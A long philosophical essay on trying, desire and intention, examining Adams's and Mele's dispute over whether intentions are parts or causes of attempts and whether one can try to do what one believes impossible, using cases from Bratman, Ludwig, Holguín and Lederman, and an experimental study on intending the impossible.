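Her example is a version of Bratman's case, in which a man plays two linked video games at once and shoots at a target in each. The games shut down if he is about to hit both targets, so he can hit either one but not both. In Bratman's original case, nothing suggests that the player would mind hitting either target, so the case does not yet separate trying from wanting. To separate them, the player would need a reason to try to hit a target that is not also a reason to hit it.

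Holguín and Lederman also cite Hornsby, along with Mele and Hugh McCann, on this difference between reasons. A reason to do something is normally also a reason to try to do it, but some reasons apply only to trying. They suggest that this explains why Adams's view seems so natural. They think that if all of a rational person's reasons for trying to do something are also reasons for doing it, the person wants to do it. For example, if Dave wants to quit for the sake of his lungs, his lungs give him a reason to quit, and he tries because trying is how one quits. Belton's fifty dollars and the runner's million euros, however, are reasons only for trying.

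Holguín and Lederman do not think that these cases are rare. A coach may tell someone to try to touch the ceiling just to make him jump higher. People advise a friend who cannot sleep to try to count to a million, and the friend who does so hopes to fall asleep long before he gets there. Adams might say, however, that the friend is only trying to fall asleep by counting.

Holguín and Lederman think that trying without wanting to succeed takes some sophistication, because it depends on thinking about the effects of the attempt itself. They suggest that for much of the animal kingdom, trying may be a reliable sign of desire. A dog that scratches at a closed door presumably wants it open. If its owner trained it to scratch the door for a biscuit, there would be little reason to say that it was trying to open the door.

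## Trying without intending success or thinking it possible

Belton does not care whether he solves the chess problem, but he might still be settled on solving it. Someone could therefore try to do something, and intend to succeed, without wanting to succeed. Adams thinks that anyone who tries to A intends to A, and that nobody can try to do what he believes he has no chance of doing. Ludwig accepts the first claim but rejects the second. Holguín and Lederman reject both.

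### The Simple View

According to the Simple View, a person who does A intentionally must intend to do A. Bratman (1984) named the view and argued against it in *Two Faces of Intention*, and Adams has defended it since 1986. Bratman admits that common sense tends to support it. Someone who is intentionally starting her car surely intends to do something, and the obvious candidate is to start the car.

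Adams accepts that doing A intentionally requires trying to A, and that trying to A requires intending to A. Together, these claims entail the Simple View, on which doing A intentionally requires intending to A. So if someone can do A intentionally without intending to, at least one of the two claims is false.

Side effects are one possible counterexample. Holguín and Lederman retell a case of Bratman's in which a runner knows that a marathon will ruin his heirloom shoes. He runs anyway and ruins them, plausibly on purpose, though he neither tried nor intended to. Adams would say that the runner ruined the shoes knowingly but not intentionally. People's judgments about such cases differ, so Bratman's main argument uses a result the agent aims at.

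### Two targets

In the first stage of Bratman's example, a player guides a "missile" into a target in a difficult video game. She doubts that she will hit it, but she does so through skill, and so hits it intentionally. In the second stage, she plays two such games at once, one with each hand. She tries equally hard at both, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. In the third stage, she learns that the games are linked so that both machines shut down if both missiles are about to hit. She can therefore hit either target, but not both. Hitting either one earns a reward, and she decides that playing both games still gives her the best chance of getting it. She again hits target 1 through skill.

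Bratman's argument then runs as follows:

1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, she intends to hit target 1.
3. She treats the two targets alike, so she also intends to hit target 2.
4. She knows that she cannot hit both, so it is irrational for her to have both intentions.
5. But she is not being irrational.

Bratman concludes that she has neither intention and that the Simple View is false.

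The fourth step rests on the purpose of intentions, which is to coordinate what people do over time. To serve this purpose, a rational person's intentions must fit together into a plan that could succeed if her beliefs are true. Desires need not fit together this way. Someone who knows she has time for only one can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but she cannot sensibly intend to do both.

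A defender of the Simple View might say that the player intends only to hit one of the two targets, and that this is all she does intentionally. Bratman agrees that this would be true of someone who fired a single gun at a pair of targets, hoping to hit one or the other. But his player watches each target separately and adjusts each hand accordingly. She stops aiming at target 1 because she sees that she has hit it.

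Ludwig replies that guiding a missile towards a target is not the same as trying to hit it. He imagines a game in which the player wins only by hitting both targets. She still guides each missile separately, but if she hits only target 1, she has not succeeded at anything she was trying to do. Ludwig infers that she was trying to hit the two together, and not trying to hit each. In Bratman's game, he argues, the player is trying to hit one or the other, and guiding two missiles is her way of doing it. Ludwig adds that trying, like intending, aims to make the world fit its content, so trying to do two things one knows to be incompatible would be as irrational as intending to do both.

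Neither reply is convincing. Someone who is trying to build a house also tries to lay the foundations, even if foundations alone are worthless to her. Similarly, the player in Ludwig's game can try to hit target 1 as part of trying to hit both. Bratman's reason for requiring intentions to be consistent also does not apply to attempts. A woman who intends to spend August in Florida can let her flat for that month, but one who is trying to win a free holiday there should wait before letting hers. She can also try to win a holiday in Alaska for the same month.

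If Bratman is right, trying to hit a target does not require intending to hit that target. Adams can still hold that an intention is part of the player's attempt to hit target 1, because Bratman thinks that the player must intend something, such as to hit one of the two targets. But this is not an intention to hit target 1, so Adams would need something else, such as the player's plan for each hand, to explain why the movements of one hand are an attempt to hit that target.

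### Expecting to fail

Mele has a different reason for separating trying from intending. Philosophers have proposed several conditions on what a person who intends to A must believe. In *Trying Cognitivism*, Archer defends a strong one, that a person who intends to do something believes he will do it. Defenders of this thesis often say that someone who is unsure of success intends only to try. Bratman doubts such strong conditions because of cases like that of a cyclist who plans to stop at a bookshop on the way home. The cyclist does not believe he will stop, because he knows he tends to go into "automatic pilot" on his bike and may ride past.

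Mele's condition is weaker. *Impossible Intentions* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri 2021) reports it as the requirement that a person who intends to A must not believe that he probably will not A. The cyclist meets this condition as long as he has no settled opinion about whether he will forget. Belton presumably expects to fail, so on Mele's view he does not intend to solve the problem, and would not even if he badly wanted to.

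The same is true of much ordinary trying. Golfers try to hit holes-in-one, and thieves try to guess safe combinations, knowing that they will almost certainly fail. If Mele's condition is right, they do not intend to succeed.

Adams holds that to be settled on doing one's best to A is to intend to A. By this standard, if Belton is settled on doing his best for the fifty dollars, he intends to solve the problem, whatever he thinks of his chances. The golfer likewise intends to hit a hole-in-one.

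The disagreement arises partly because an intention normally both gives a person something to plan around and guides what she does. The golfer cannot reasonably plan around a hole-in-one, for example by ordering champagne before she swings. In this respect she is not settled on getting one, and Mele's condition fits. But she does use the hole to guide her swing, and this function of intention matters most to Adams.

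In an example of Davidson's, a man types with a stack of carbon paper, trying to make ten legible copies, and doubts that he can. If he succeeds through skill, he seems to have made ten copies intentionally. But if he thought he would probably fail, Mele's condition implies that he did not intend to make ten, and so the Simple View is false. Adams can argue instead that since the man made ten copies intentionally, he must have intended to, and so Mele's condition is false. Bratman points out that a defender of the Simple View could plausibly answer a condition like Archer's in this way.

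The two-target game is a harder case for Adams. The player is settled on doing her best to hit each target, so by Adams's standard she intends to hit each, though she knows she cannot hit both. He would have to say either that such intentions can be rational or, as Ludwig does, that she is not really trying to hit each.

### Flying the Atlantic by typing

Adams thinks belief limits trying, but his condition is much weaker than the one Mele places on intending. A person can try to A while expecting to fail, as long as he does not believe that what he is doing has no chance of success. McGinn similarly thinks, in *Trying*, that a man who believes it impossible to jump to the moon cannot try to do so, though he can try to jump some of the distance or try to look as if he were trying.

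Ludwig defends the autonomy thesis, that one can intend to do something one believes to be impossible. He thinks that trying to A entails intending to A, so he needs this thesis to explain how people can try to do what they believe to be impossible. In an example from his 1992 paper *Impossible Doings*, retold by Buckwalter and colleagues, a man's broken-down car is blocking an angry neighbour's. He knows that the battery is dead, but he tries to start the car to pacify the neighbour.

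Adams replied that every trying is a trying to do some particular thing, and that something must make it so. If belief sets no limit on what a person can be trying to do, it seems that Ludwig could sit typing the abstract of a paper and thereby be trying to fly across the Atlantic. This is absurd, and Adams's explanation is that Ludwig fails the belief condition, because he believes that typing has no chance of getting him across.

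Ludwig opens his 1995 reply with a short story, "The Ledge" by Lawrence Sargent Hall. A fisherman takes his son and nephew duck hunting on a rock off the coast of Maine that the sea covers at high tide, and their skiff drifts away. As the water rises in the dark, he wedges his legs into a crevice and lifts his son onto his shoulders, meaning to hold him there as long as it takes. Ludwig thinks the fisherman is trying to save his son and knows he cannot. In his view, it would misrepresent the story to say that the fisherman is going through the motions, or is deluded, or means only to keep the boy alive for as long as possible.

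The story is moving, but it is not a clear case. The fisherman tells his son to kick off his boots and swim for the island if he falls. That advice makes little sense coming from a man who is certain the boy will drown.

Ludwig's other main example is cleaner. An office worker who has never played softball is convinced that he cannot hit a ball 50 metres. A friend insists that he could if he tried. To prove the friend wrong, he swings hard, and the ball flies 55 metres. He then finds that he can do it repeatedly, so the hit was not an accident. Ludwig concludes that the man tried to hit the ball over 50 metres and did so intentionally. If the Simple View is true, he also intended to, even though he believed it impossible. Adams holds the Simple View, so the example can be used against his own view of how intention relates to belief.

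Adams could reply that the man was trying only to swing as hard as he could, so he was surprised by the distance and did not hit the ball that far intentionally. The later hits do not count against this reply, because by then he knew he could do it. But the friend challenged him to try to hit the ball 50 metres, not just to swing hard, and he needs to take up that challenge to prove his point. If he swung with all his strength but sent the ball straight into the ground, she could fairly object that he had not tried.

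### How near success would have to be

Ludwig still has to say why the swing is an attempt and the typing is not. He starts from the idea that a person trying to A thinks of what he is doing as designed to bring A about. To explain how someone can think this of an activity he expects to be useless, Ludwig compares activities with tools. A badly made wrench that cannot turn a bolt is still a wrench, because a few repairs would make it work. A steel ball that a wrench factory makes by mistake is not a defective wrench, because it would need far too many changes to work as one.

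He puts this in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things might have been. The agent's "notional world" is the world as the agent believes it to be. An activity can count as trying to A if it would succeed in some world close enough to the notional one. If a driver thinks her battery is too low to start the car, turning the key can still be an attempt to start it, because only the charge would have to be different. If she thinks the car has no engine, turning the key may not count. Almost everything the typist believes about typing would have to be false for it to carry him across the Atlantic.

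There is no exact limit to how close is close enough, but Ludwig gives a sufficient condition for being too far away. An activity does not count as trying if the person could instead do something that would succeed in a significantly nearer world. Holding the bat out over the plate is not trying to hit the ball 50 metres, because a hard swing comes much closer to working. Ludwig applies the same rule to a man who has accepted a challenge to try to end world hunger, and concludes that making coffee in his kitchen does not count but sending thirty dollars to UNICEF does. The verdict on the donation is doubtful, since most people would say that the man was trying to help, not that he was trying to end world hunger.

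Ludwig does not explain all of Adams's other examples by distance. In one, a man thinks up a device that would start his car when he whistles, but never builds it. If he whistles now, he is not trying to start the car. Ludwig's main explanation is that the man has no reason to start it by whistling, because he thinks it will not work. If he had installed the device and the battery were dead, he could whistle to show a doubtful friend that the car would not start.

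Another of Adams's examples concerns a man who has lost his right arm. Nothing he does with the stump counts as trying to move the arm in the usual way. Ludwig explains that such an attempt presupposes an attached arm, and adds that believing he still had one would make no difference. This is hard to reconcile with Ludwig's 2021 paper, which includes among ordinary cases of trying a man who has lost a leg, occasionally forgets, and tries to move it. The forgetful man's belief clearly does make a difference. Ludwig could have handled both men with his general test, because only the forgetful man's notional world contains the missing limb.

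Holguín and Lederman present harder cases. It is mathematically impossible to trisect a 60-degree angle with only a straightedge and compass. A teacher who knows this can still try to do it in front of a class to show how the attempt fails. There is no possible world in which she succeeds, so we cannot measure how close one is. They also imagine a wall with a weak section that would fall at a touch and a strong section that nobody could move. A man can try to push the wall over at the strong section, for exercise, although he could easily succeed a few steps away. This case counts against Ludwig's rule about better alternatives.

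These cases leave his starting idea intact. The teacher thinks of her arcs and lines as steps in a trisection, and the man thinks of pushing as a way to topple a wall. Holguín and Lederman make a similar point about a person told to try to lift a rock while staying still. He may say he doesn't know how to try. They think this is because no way of trying has occurred to him, not because he believes the task impossible. If someone asks him to lift the rock with his mind, he will probably stare at it, screw up his face and imagine it rising.

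So there does seem to be a limit on trying, but it depends on how a person sees what he is doing, not on whether he thinks it could work. The typist sees his typing as a way to write an abstract and not as a way to cross an ocean, so he is not trying to cross one. Adams's explanation is neater, because it is easier to say what someone believes to be impossible than what he sees as a way of doing something. Ludwig accepts that his own account is untidy, but he thinks a theory should fit our judgments about cases. As he describes it, Adams starts with a simple theory and redescribes the cases that do not fit.

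### Intending the impossible

Holguín and Lederman accept that the softball player tries to do what he believes impossible, but deny that he intends to do it. They think the man who pushes on the wall for exercise clearly does not intend to push it over, and that you clearly do not intend to beat the fragile friend at chess. They add that if intending to A requires thinking that one might A, as many philosophers believe, then their cases of trying to do what one believes impossible are also cases of trying without intending.

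Gilbert Harman had earlier given the example of someone who tries, as a test, to defeat a nuclear power plant's security system without intending to defeat it. Ludwig thinks this example depends on confusing two senses of "try". One can try a security system, as one tries figs or a new diet, without intending to defeat it. But if one tests the system by trying to defeat it, defeating it is one's goal.

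Ludwig grants that people would not normally say that they intend to do what they think impossible. He explains this much as Grice does for "try": we usually intend only what we think we have some chance of doing, so saying "I intend to lift this boulder" suggests that the speaker thinks she might lift it. If this is only a suggestion, then by Grice's test she should be able to withdraw it without contradiction. "I'll try to lift it, though I know I can't" sounds fine, but "I intend to lift it, though I know I can't" sounds much worse, which is some evidence against Ludwig. Holguín and Lederman notice the same contrast with "decide". To their ears, a person who is certain that the wall will stay up can say that he is trying to push it over, but not that he has decided to.

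Buckwalter and colleagues tested how other people use these words. In their first experiment, 540 adults in the United States each read one of five stories based on philosophers' examples. The characters were a captured soldier facing torture, a lifeguard with a drowning swimmer, a heroin addict, a physicist working on a proof, and the man with the broken-down car. Half the participants read that the character believed success was impossible, said so, and then added, for example, "I will withstand the torture". The other half read that the character believed success was possible.

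Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating for "intends" was 6.32 when the character thought success possible and 5.25 when the character thought it impossible, still well above the midpoint of 4. Participants also tended to agree that the character who thought success impossible had decided to do it (average 5.44). This agreement goes against Holguín and Lederman's judgment about "decide".

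The other two experiments used only the story of Sabrina, the physicist, and made people choose between two answers. Some chose between "does intend" and "does not intend" to solve the proof. Others chose between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends". The third experiment repeated the second choice, but with a sentence added to the story saying Sabrina had cancelled all her other work to concentrate on the proof. The table shows how many said she intended to solve it.

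| Choice offered | Sabrina thinks it impossible | Sabrina thinks it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Does or does not intend | 62 of 66 (94%) | 77 of 77 (100%) |
| Actually intends or is only telling herself so | 32 of 69 (46%) | 72 of 78 (92%) |
| The same choice, after she cancels her other work | 49 of 60 (82%) | 77 of 80 (96%) |

Buckwalter and colleagues conclude that the ordinary concept of intention allows people to intend what they believe is impossible. They suggest that the figure drops to 46 per cent because such an intention seems irrational, so people want stronger evidence before ascribing it.

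The added sentence may have worked partly by making people doubt that Sabrina really thought a solution impossible. A woman who says "I will solve the proof" and gives up all her other work does not behave like someone who is sure that it has no solution. In both experiments the researchers excluded participants who gave the wrong answer about what Sabrina believed. If the groups were about equal in size at the start, nearly all of those excluded had read that she thought a solution impossible and answered that she thought it possible. They would have made up about 13 per cent of those who read that version in the second experiment and about a quarter in the third. Some participants who gave the right answer may have had the same doubt.

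The method is also open to doubt. Renee Rushing and Romy Vekony found that people will agree that someone did a thing intentionally even when the thing did not happen, according to Florida State University's *Graduate students Renee Rushing and Romy Vekony publish article in Analysis*. They think it more reasonable to distrust such direct questions than to conclude that people are badly wrong about intentional action. Buckwalter and colleagues asked about intending, which does not require success, so the finding is a reason for caution but does not apply directly to their study. Their study gives Ludwig some support, but because Sabrina wants the prize for a solution, a story about someone who tries only to prove that she will fail would test his thesis better.

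### Why trying usually comes with all three

If people can try to do something without believing success is possible, wanting it or intending it, we need to explain why so many philosophers have thought otherwise. Holguín and Lederman explain why trying usually goes with all three through a principle they call Paradigmatic Trying. When all of a rational person's reasons for trying to A are also reasons for A-ing, she wants and intends to A, and her beliefs leave it open that she will. The principle does not cover the softball player, who has a reason for trying that is not a reason for succeeding.

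If Ludwig is right about what the fisherman believes, the case seems to be a counterexample. The fisherman's love for his son is his reason both for trying to save him and for saving him. But Ludwig remarks that it would have been ignoble not to try. A father may feel that he owes his son the attempt even when it is hopeless, and this reason for trying does not depend on success. On that reading, the case fits the principle.

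Two-target games are a bigger problem for the principle. The player is rational, and her reason for trying to hit target 1, the reward, is equally a reason for hitting it. The principle therefore implies that she intends to hit target 1 and, by the same reasoning, target 2. But Bratman showed that intending both is irrational. Holguín and Lederman could add that the principle applies only when a person is not pursuing incompatible goals. They offer the principle tentatively, and with this restriction it would still explain most of the pattern.

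### Trying to try

Holguín and Lederman need these conclusions to support their further thesis that trying to do something just is trying to try to do it. If they are right, nobody can try to make an attempt and fail to make one.

A belief condition like Adams's would refute the thesis that trying to try entails trying. Suppose a man is certain that squaring the circle is impossible but thinks, as Holguín and Lederman do, that people can try to do impossible things. If Adams is right, the man cannot try to square the circle. But he believes that he can try, so Adams's condition allows him to try to try. He could then try to try without trying. Similar counterexamples would arise if trying required a certain desire or intention.

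Their positive argument is that it is hard to describe what failing to try would be like. Suppose someone says that he did not try to lift the rock with his mind, but did try to try. If he held back on purpose, he must have had some idea of how to try to try without trying, and it is unclear what that could be. If he did not hold back, something else must have gone wrong, and that is equally unclear. Screwing up his face differently would hardly have turned a failed attempt at trying into a real one. And a person who is told to "try to try something impossible" can comply by pushing on a wall.

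One objection concerns a yoga student whose teacher tells the class to breathe from the diaphragm naturally, without trying to. The student fails because she tries to breathe that way. She seems not to have tried to try, since she was trying not to try. Holguín and Lederman answer that someone can try to do a thing and try not to do it at the same time. For example, a darts player may have learned that her best way of hitting the bullseye is to try not to hit it and to aim a foot above it instead.

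Ludwig, who thinks that nobody can try to try, makes a similar observation. He finds "I am trying to try to open the door" odd because the first steps towards trying to open the door are already the first steps towards opening it, so anyone who takes them is already trying to open it. Holguín and Lederman could accept this explanation and say that the sentence is odd because it is redundant, not because it is false.

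Adams's smoker, who would like to acquire the desire to quit, is a more serious test. Suppose he visits a hypnotist to acquire it. On Adams's view he cannot yet try to quit, because he lacks the desire, but he seems to be trying to get himself to try. Holguín and Lederman can say that he is already trying to quit, because they use "try" very broadly. In their sense, a woman who bought plane tickets to Nepal and then had to cancel her trip has tried to climb Everest. Ludwig would call buying the tickets preparation, as he does with buying paint for the house. The more preparation counts as trying, the harder it is to find someone who tries to try without trying. If preparation does not count, the smoker can visit the hypnotist in order to try to quit and still not have begun trying to quit afterward.

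## Whether the intention is a part or a cause

When Alice pushes at the stuck door, her intention to open it starts her pushing and keeps her pushing until she gives up. Adams and Mele can both accept this. Adams adds that the intention is part of her trying, while Mele treats it as a cause of her trying. It is hard to say whether this difference has any further consequences.

### The causal view

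In *Springs of Action* (1992), Mele set out his account of how actions come about. Like Bratman, he distinguishes intending from wanting. In one of his examples, Ed wants to return an insult more than he wants to refrain, and even expects to return it. But he has moral qualms and is still deliberating, so he does not yet intend to return it.

Applied to trying, the causal view makes three claims:

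- The agent has a proximal intention to A, or some other state that moves him to try to A.
- This state starts bodily or mental events directed at A, and sustains and guides them while they last.
- The trying consists of those events, and the state that produces them is not one of them.

The component view rejects only the last claim and still allows that intentions cause things. In *The Volitive and the Executive Function of Intentions*, Lumer describes a widely held view that intentions represent an action, tend to cause it, and guide and sustain its execution. He lists Adams among the philosophers who accept this view.

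Mele's idea of a proximal intention fits the causal view. According to *Disjunctivism about Intending*, Mele regards it as a kind of prior intention that the agent is carrying out or is about to carry out. Searle's intention in action, by contrast, is a separate state that partly constitutes the action. A state that can exist before the action is a natural candidate for its cause, though it may still become part of the action later.

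Harry Frankfurt objected in 1978 that causal theories describe what comes before an action and leave out what is distinctive of it, the agent's ability to intervene and control what is happening. On Mele's account, the intention continues to control the movement after starting it, so Frankfurt's objection does not clearly favour the component view over Mele's.

### The dispute that the joint paper skirts

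A footnote in the joint 1992 paper describes an intention as causing a trying. Benny intends to raise his arm tomorrow, and that intention could make him try to raise it now only in some abnormal way. The footnote suggests that a different intention, to raise the arm now, could cause that trying in the normal way. Read literally, this is the causal view, in a paper that Adams co-wrote. But Adams could accept the wording and still hold that the intention is part of the trying, since people also say that the first shot started a battle when the shot was part of the battle.

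Two years later, Mele remarked that the joint paper skirts one of his disputes with Adams. The order of Mele's notes suggests that this is most likely the dispute about whether trying to A requires an intention to A, rather than the one about parts and causes. The remark comes five notes after he mentions the component view and immediately before a note on whether Belton, the indifferent chess player, intends to solve his problem. In that note, Mele predicts that Adams will count being settled on doing one's best as enough for intending, and he rejects this.

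Holguín and Lederman, however, cite the joint paper among works that defend such a requirement. If they read it correctly, the paper is closer to Adams's position than to Mele's, which would have given Mele a reason to point out that he and Adams still disagreed. Either way, the footnote about Benny is poor evidence of what Adams and Mele had agreed about parts and causes.

### Can a part cause its whole?

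A simple argument against the component view starts from the fact that intentions explain attempts. Alice tried to open the door because she intended to open it, so her intention caused her trying. But nothing can cause a whole that it is part of, so her intention was not part of her trying.

The philosopher David Lewis held that a cause and its effect must be distinct, and that a part is not distinct from its whole. In an example he borrowed from Jaegwon Kim, someone who writes "Larry" also writes "rr", but neither act of writing causes the other.

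The component theorist can reply that the intention causes the remaining parts. If the first domino in a line topples and the others follow, we may say that its fall brought down the line, meaning that it brought down the others. In the same way, Alice's intention caused her to turn the knob and push.

It is also doubtful that parts never cause their wholes. When a road bridge over the Mississippi in Minnesota collapsed in 2007, investigators traced the collapse to steel plates that joined parts of the frame and were too thin. The buckling of the plates was part of the collapse, and it is natural to say that it caused the collapse. Lewis could insist that the buckling caused only the rest of the collapse, but then the component theorist can say that the intention causes only the rest of the trying, so the argument fails either way.

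If the intention explains only the pushing, as the component view holds, the attempt itself can still be explained, usually by something that came before the intention. "Because his doctor frightened him" is a better answer to why Dave tried to quit smoking than "because he intended to". The doctor's warning came before the intention and, on both views, lies outside the attempt.

### An intention that comes before the attempt

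Dave may have intended since New Year to quit, but made no attempt until he threw out the pack in March. If his intention was part of the attempt, it seems the attempt must have begun at New Year.

Adams can answer that the old intention only gave rise to a proximal one, and that the proximal one is part of the trying. But a proximal intention can also come too early to be part of it. Suppose Alice arrives at the door with a bag in each hand. She intends to open it now, but for a second or two she stands there and does nothing.

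A better answer is that something can exist before it becomes part of a process. A thermostat can be set to 20 degrees all summer before the setting plays any part in heating the house. Bratman likewise says that an intention for the future will control the action if it survives until the agent sees that the time has come, and if nothing interferes. Alice's intention could exist while she stands at the door and become part of her trying only when it takes effect.

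A related objection is that intentions and tryings belong to different categories. Audi, in *Volition, Intention, and Responsibility* (1994), argues that intentions are states and probably never events, since they do not happen, although forming an intention is an event. He compares intentions to the brittleness of glass, which can be present indefinitely without having any effect. An intention therefore needs some event to trigger it to produce an action. Audi does not apply the comparison to the component view, but it suggests an argument against that view, since a glass breaks partly because it is brittle, yet its brittleness is not part of the breaking.

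Illnesses seem to be processes with states among their parts, which weakens this objection. Flu is a process, and the fever that lasts for most of it is a state. The fever is part of the flu and causes other parts of it, such as sweating and exhaustion. An intention could likewise be part of a trying and cause other parts of it. Adams also has reason to think that intentions are more like the fever than like brittleness, because on the feedback model an intention keeps controlling the movements after starting them.

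Adams would concede the main point to the causal view if he tried to avoid the objection by saying that only the intention's taking effect, and not the intention itself, is part of the trying. On the causal view, too, the trying can start when the intention takes effect.

### Could any evidence decide between them?

A perfect record of Alice's brain and body would show when her intention formed, when signals left her brain and when her muscles contracted. Adams and Mele could both accept every entry. They would also agree on what would have happened in other circumstances. Without the intention, she would not have pushed. If she had lost it halfway through, she would have stopped, unless something else had kept her going.

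Knowing whether the same attempt could have had a different intention behind it would not tell us whether the intention was a part or a cause. The causal view seems to allow a different intention, since the same fire could perhaps have started from a different match, while the component view seems to rule it out. But wholes do not always need the parts they actually have. The bridge had many parts whose failure could have brought it down, so perhaps the same collapse could have started at a different joint. And some effects do need their actual causes. It is hard to see how the human species could have existed without the ancestors from which it evolved.

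The two views need not disagree about when a trying begins. If a trying starts as soon as its first part exists, then on the component view Alice was already trying while she stood there with her bags. But if her intention became part of the trying only when it took effect, her trying began when the intention produced its first signals, and the causal view can give the same starting time. The views then agree on when she began to try and when she stopped, and disagree only on whether the intention was part of the trying.

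Holguín and Lederman consider a simple picture on which trying to do something is just beginning to do it or being in the process of doing it. They find the picture attractive but too simple, because someone can begin to fall by accident, and people are often digesting a meal without trying to. It leaves out the agent's contribution. One can add that the process must include the right intention, or that the right intention must cause it. Either requirement excludes the fall and the digestion.

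The question therefore looks like a matter of classification, unless one way of drawing the boundary explains something the other cannot. Dretske thought that including the inner cause explained something.

### Mele's reply to Dretske

According to Mele, Dretske used the component view in *Explaining Behavior* to show how the content of a mental state can matter to what a person does, and in "The Metaphysics of Freedom" (1992) to argue that free action is possible. Mele refers readers to Hugh McCann and Scott Davison for criticisms of the argument about freedom. Mele himself had answered the argument about content in "Dretske's Intricate Behavior" (1991).

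Mele argues there against the claim that the component view is instrumental in solving the problem of content. One can reject this claim without showing that the component view is false.

Ludwig's thermostat example helps show why the view may not be needed. When the temperature in his house drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the thermostat turns on the heater. The drop triggers this only because an installer connected the thermostat to the heater rather than to the washing machine. Ludwig points out that the triggering cause (the drop) and the structuring cause (the installer's wiring) have the same effect, which is that the heater comes on.

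The installer's work and the drop in temperature both help to explain the same ordinary event, and neither explanation rules out the other. Similarly, the content of a man's belief that there is beer in the fridge could help to explain why his legs move without ruling out an explanation in terms of his nerves. We would not have to count the belief as part of his walking to the kitchen.

Ludwig also doubts that ordinary explanations of action cite structuring causes at all. If you were convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, had existed for only five minutes, you would still be comfortable explaining what that person did by citing his reasons, although he would have had no time for the kind of learning Dretske describes. Ludwig calls this an intuition and rests his main case on other arguments. Dretske could answer that such a person would only seem to have beliefs and desires, but that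 is a lot to accept for the sake of a theory of behaviour.

For readers who doubt that neurobiology leaves room for the philosophy of action, Adams and Mele cite both Adams's "Causal Contents" and Mele's *Springs of Action*. They could both believe that the problem had a solution without agreeing that the solution required the component view.

### What indifference refutes

Mele's examples of indifferent agents look like a more direct threat to the component view. We can use Belton, who tries to solve a chess problem for money and does not care whether he solves it, to state the argument in full:

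1. According to Adams, every trying to A has a desire to A as a part.
2. Nothing can have a part that does not exist.
3. Belton tries to solve the chess problem.
4. Belton has no desire to solve it.
5. So his trying does not have a desire to solve it as a part.
6. So it is false that every trying to A has a desire to A as a part.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Adams denies that the third and fourth can both be true. He thinks that if Belton does not want to solve the problem, he is only going through the motions and not really trying. But Belton has to look for a solution to earn his money, and his indifference does not stop him from looking, so the two premises seem compatible.

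The same example refutes a causal view on which a desire to A causes every trying to A. Belton tried to solve the problem, and a desire he never had cannot have caused his attempt. Unlike a part, which cannot be over before the whole begins, a cause can be over before its effect begins. So if Belton had wanted to solve the problem the day before, that desire might have helped cause his attempt. We can rule this out by adding to the story that he never cared about the problem.

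The argument shows that someone can try without a desire to succeed. This matters equally for both views, so it gives no reason to prefer the causal view to the component view. The argument does not refute Mele, because he can say that Belton's desire to try, which he has because of the fifty dollars, causes the attempt, rather than a desire to solve the problem.

Adams's general formula also survives, because it says that tryings consist of components, one of which causes another, without specifying that any of them is a desire to succeed. Adams could say that one component is an intention to solve the problem instead. Mele would object that Belton has no such intention, both because he expects to fail and because intending to do something includes being motivated to do it. Adams thinks that being settled on doing one's best is enough, so this repair depends on the dispute that the joint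 paper avoids.

### A desire to try as the component

Belton does want to try, and so does the runner who will receive a million euros for trying to run a fast mile. As another repair, a component theorist could say that the mental part of every trying to A is a desire to try to A, whether or not the person also wants to succeed.

On this account, trying to solve the chess problem consists of a desire to try to solve it, together with what that desire causes. Wanting to try to solve it is then wanting there to be a desire to try to solve it that has such effects. This description still contains the phrase "try to solve it", and the phrase reappears each time we replace it with its definition. The account therefore never explains what makes the attempt an attempt to solve a chess problem.

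The definition is circular, because it explains trying in terms of trying. It remains circular even if Holguín and Lederman are right that trying to try is the same thing as trying. Their thesis does imply that wanting to try to try is wanting to try, so Belton wouldn't need an endless series of different desires.

The desire might instead refer to itself. Belton could want this very desire to cause movements aimed at a solution. Then there is only one desire, so the series stops. Adams would object to this version because he sees no good reason to think intentions or desires refer to themselves. It also doesn't explain what makes the movements "aimed at a solution". If the answer is that some state in Belton represents a solution and guides his search towards it, that state already explains what he is trying to do without the self-reference.

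The repair also fits infants and animals badly. Adams's account could do without the claim that everyone who tries wants to try, but the repair depends on it. A baby who stretches towards a cup is trying to reach it. Under the repair, she must want to try to reach it, so she needs some idea of trying as well as an interest in the cup. If the desire also refers to itself, she must represent one of her own mental states.

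Mele allows that some desires refer to themselves, but he objects to saying that all intentions do, because this credits toddlers with thoughts that are too sophisticated for them. He cites psychological research, including a 1993 paper in which Alison Gopnik argued that three-year-olds are often wrong about what they believed a moment earlier. A three-year-old could still want to try something, and many of them say "let me try". But it is much less plausible that a baby wants to try to reach a cup, or that a dog scratching at a door wants to try to get out.

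A component theorist could let the desire vary, so that the baby wants the cup while Belton wants to try. Both attempts would still involve a state that represents the goal and guides what they do towards it, together with some motive for pursuing that goal. This view is more modest than the one Adams defended in 1994, but it is still a component view if the guiding state is part of the attempt. A causal theorist can accept the same states but deny that they are part of the attempt.

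### Views on which intention is not a mental state

Other philosophers reject Adams and Mele's shared assumption that an intention is a mental state that produces what the agent does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Thompson holds that intending to do something is already being in progress towards doing it intentionally. On this view, the progress may be so slight or so often interrupted that it would be odd to say the person is doing the thing.

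Russell (2018), in *Intention as action under development*, holds that an intention is an immature action, just as a tadpole is an immature frog. Russell uses the point that not every action is mature to answer three objections to identifying intentions with actions: people intend to do things when they are only preparing, when they have not taken any steps at all, and when the action is impossible.

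A woman who is buying flour to bake bread intends to bake bread but is not yet baking it. According to Russell (2021), in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, her intention is a bread-baking that currently consists of a preparatory step. When she kneads the dough, the same action consists of a productive step, and she is baking. The whole action explains its parts, since she kneads because she is baking bread.

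Russell's view is almost the reverse of Adams's. Adams holds that the intention is one part of a process and causes the other parts. For Russell, the intention is the whole action at an early stage, and the whole explains the part. Russell's account also conflicts with Mele's view, because it has no separate state that causes the action.

The causal theorist will ask how a bread-baking that has hardly begun, and may never be finished, can explain why a woman is buying flour. Russell answers that she is exercising her knowledge of how to bake bread by taking this step. But many people have that knowledge and are not using it. Russell accepts this, and uses it to show that an intention is not the same as know-how, since one can know how to play basketball without intending to play. We still need to know what distinguishes a person who is using her knowledge of baking from one who is not. Adams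 and Mele answer that the person using it is settled on baking bread.

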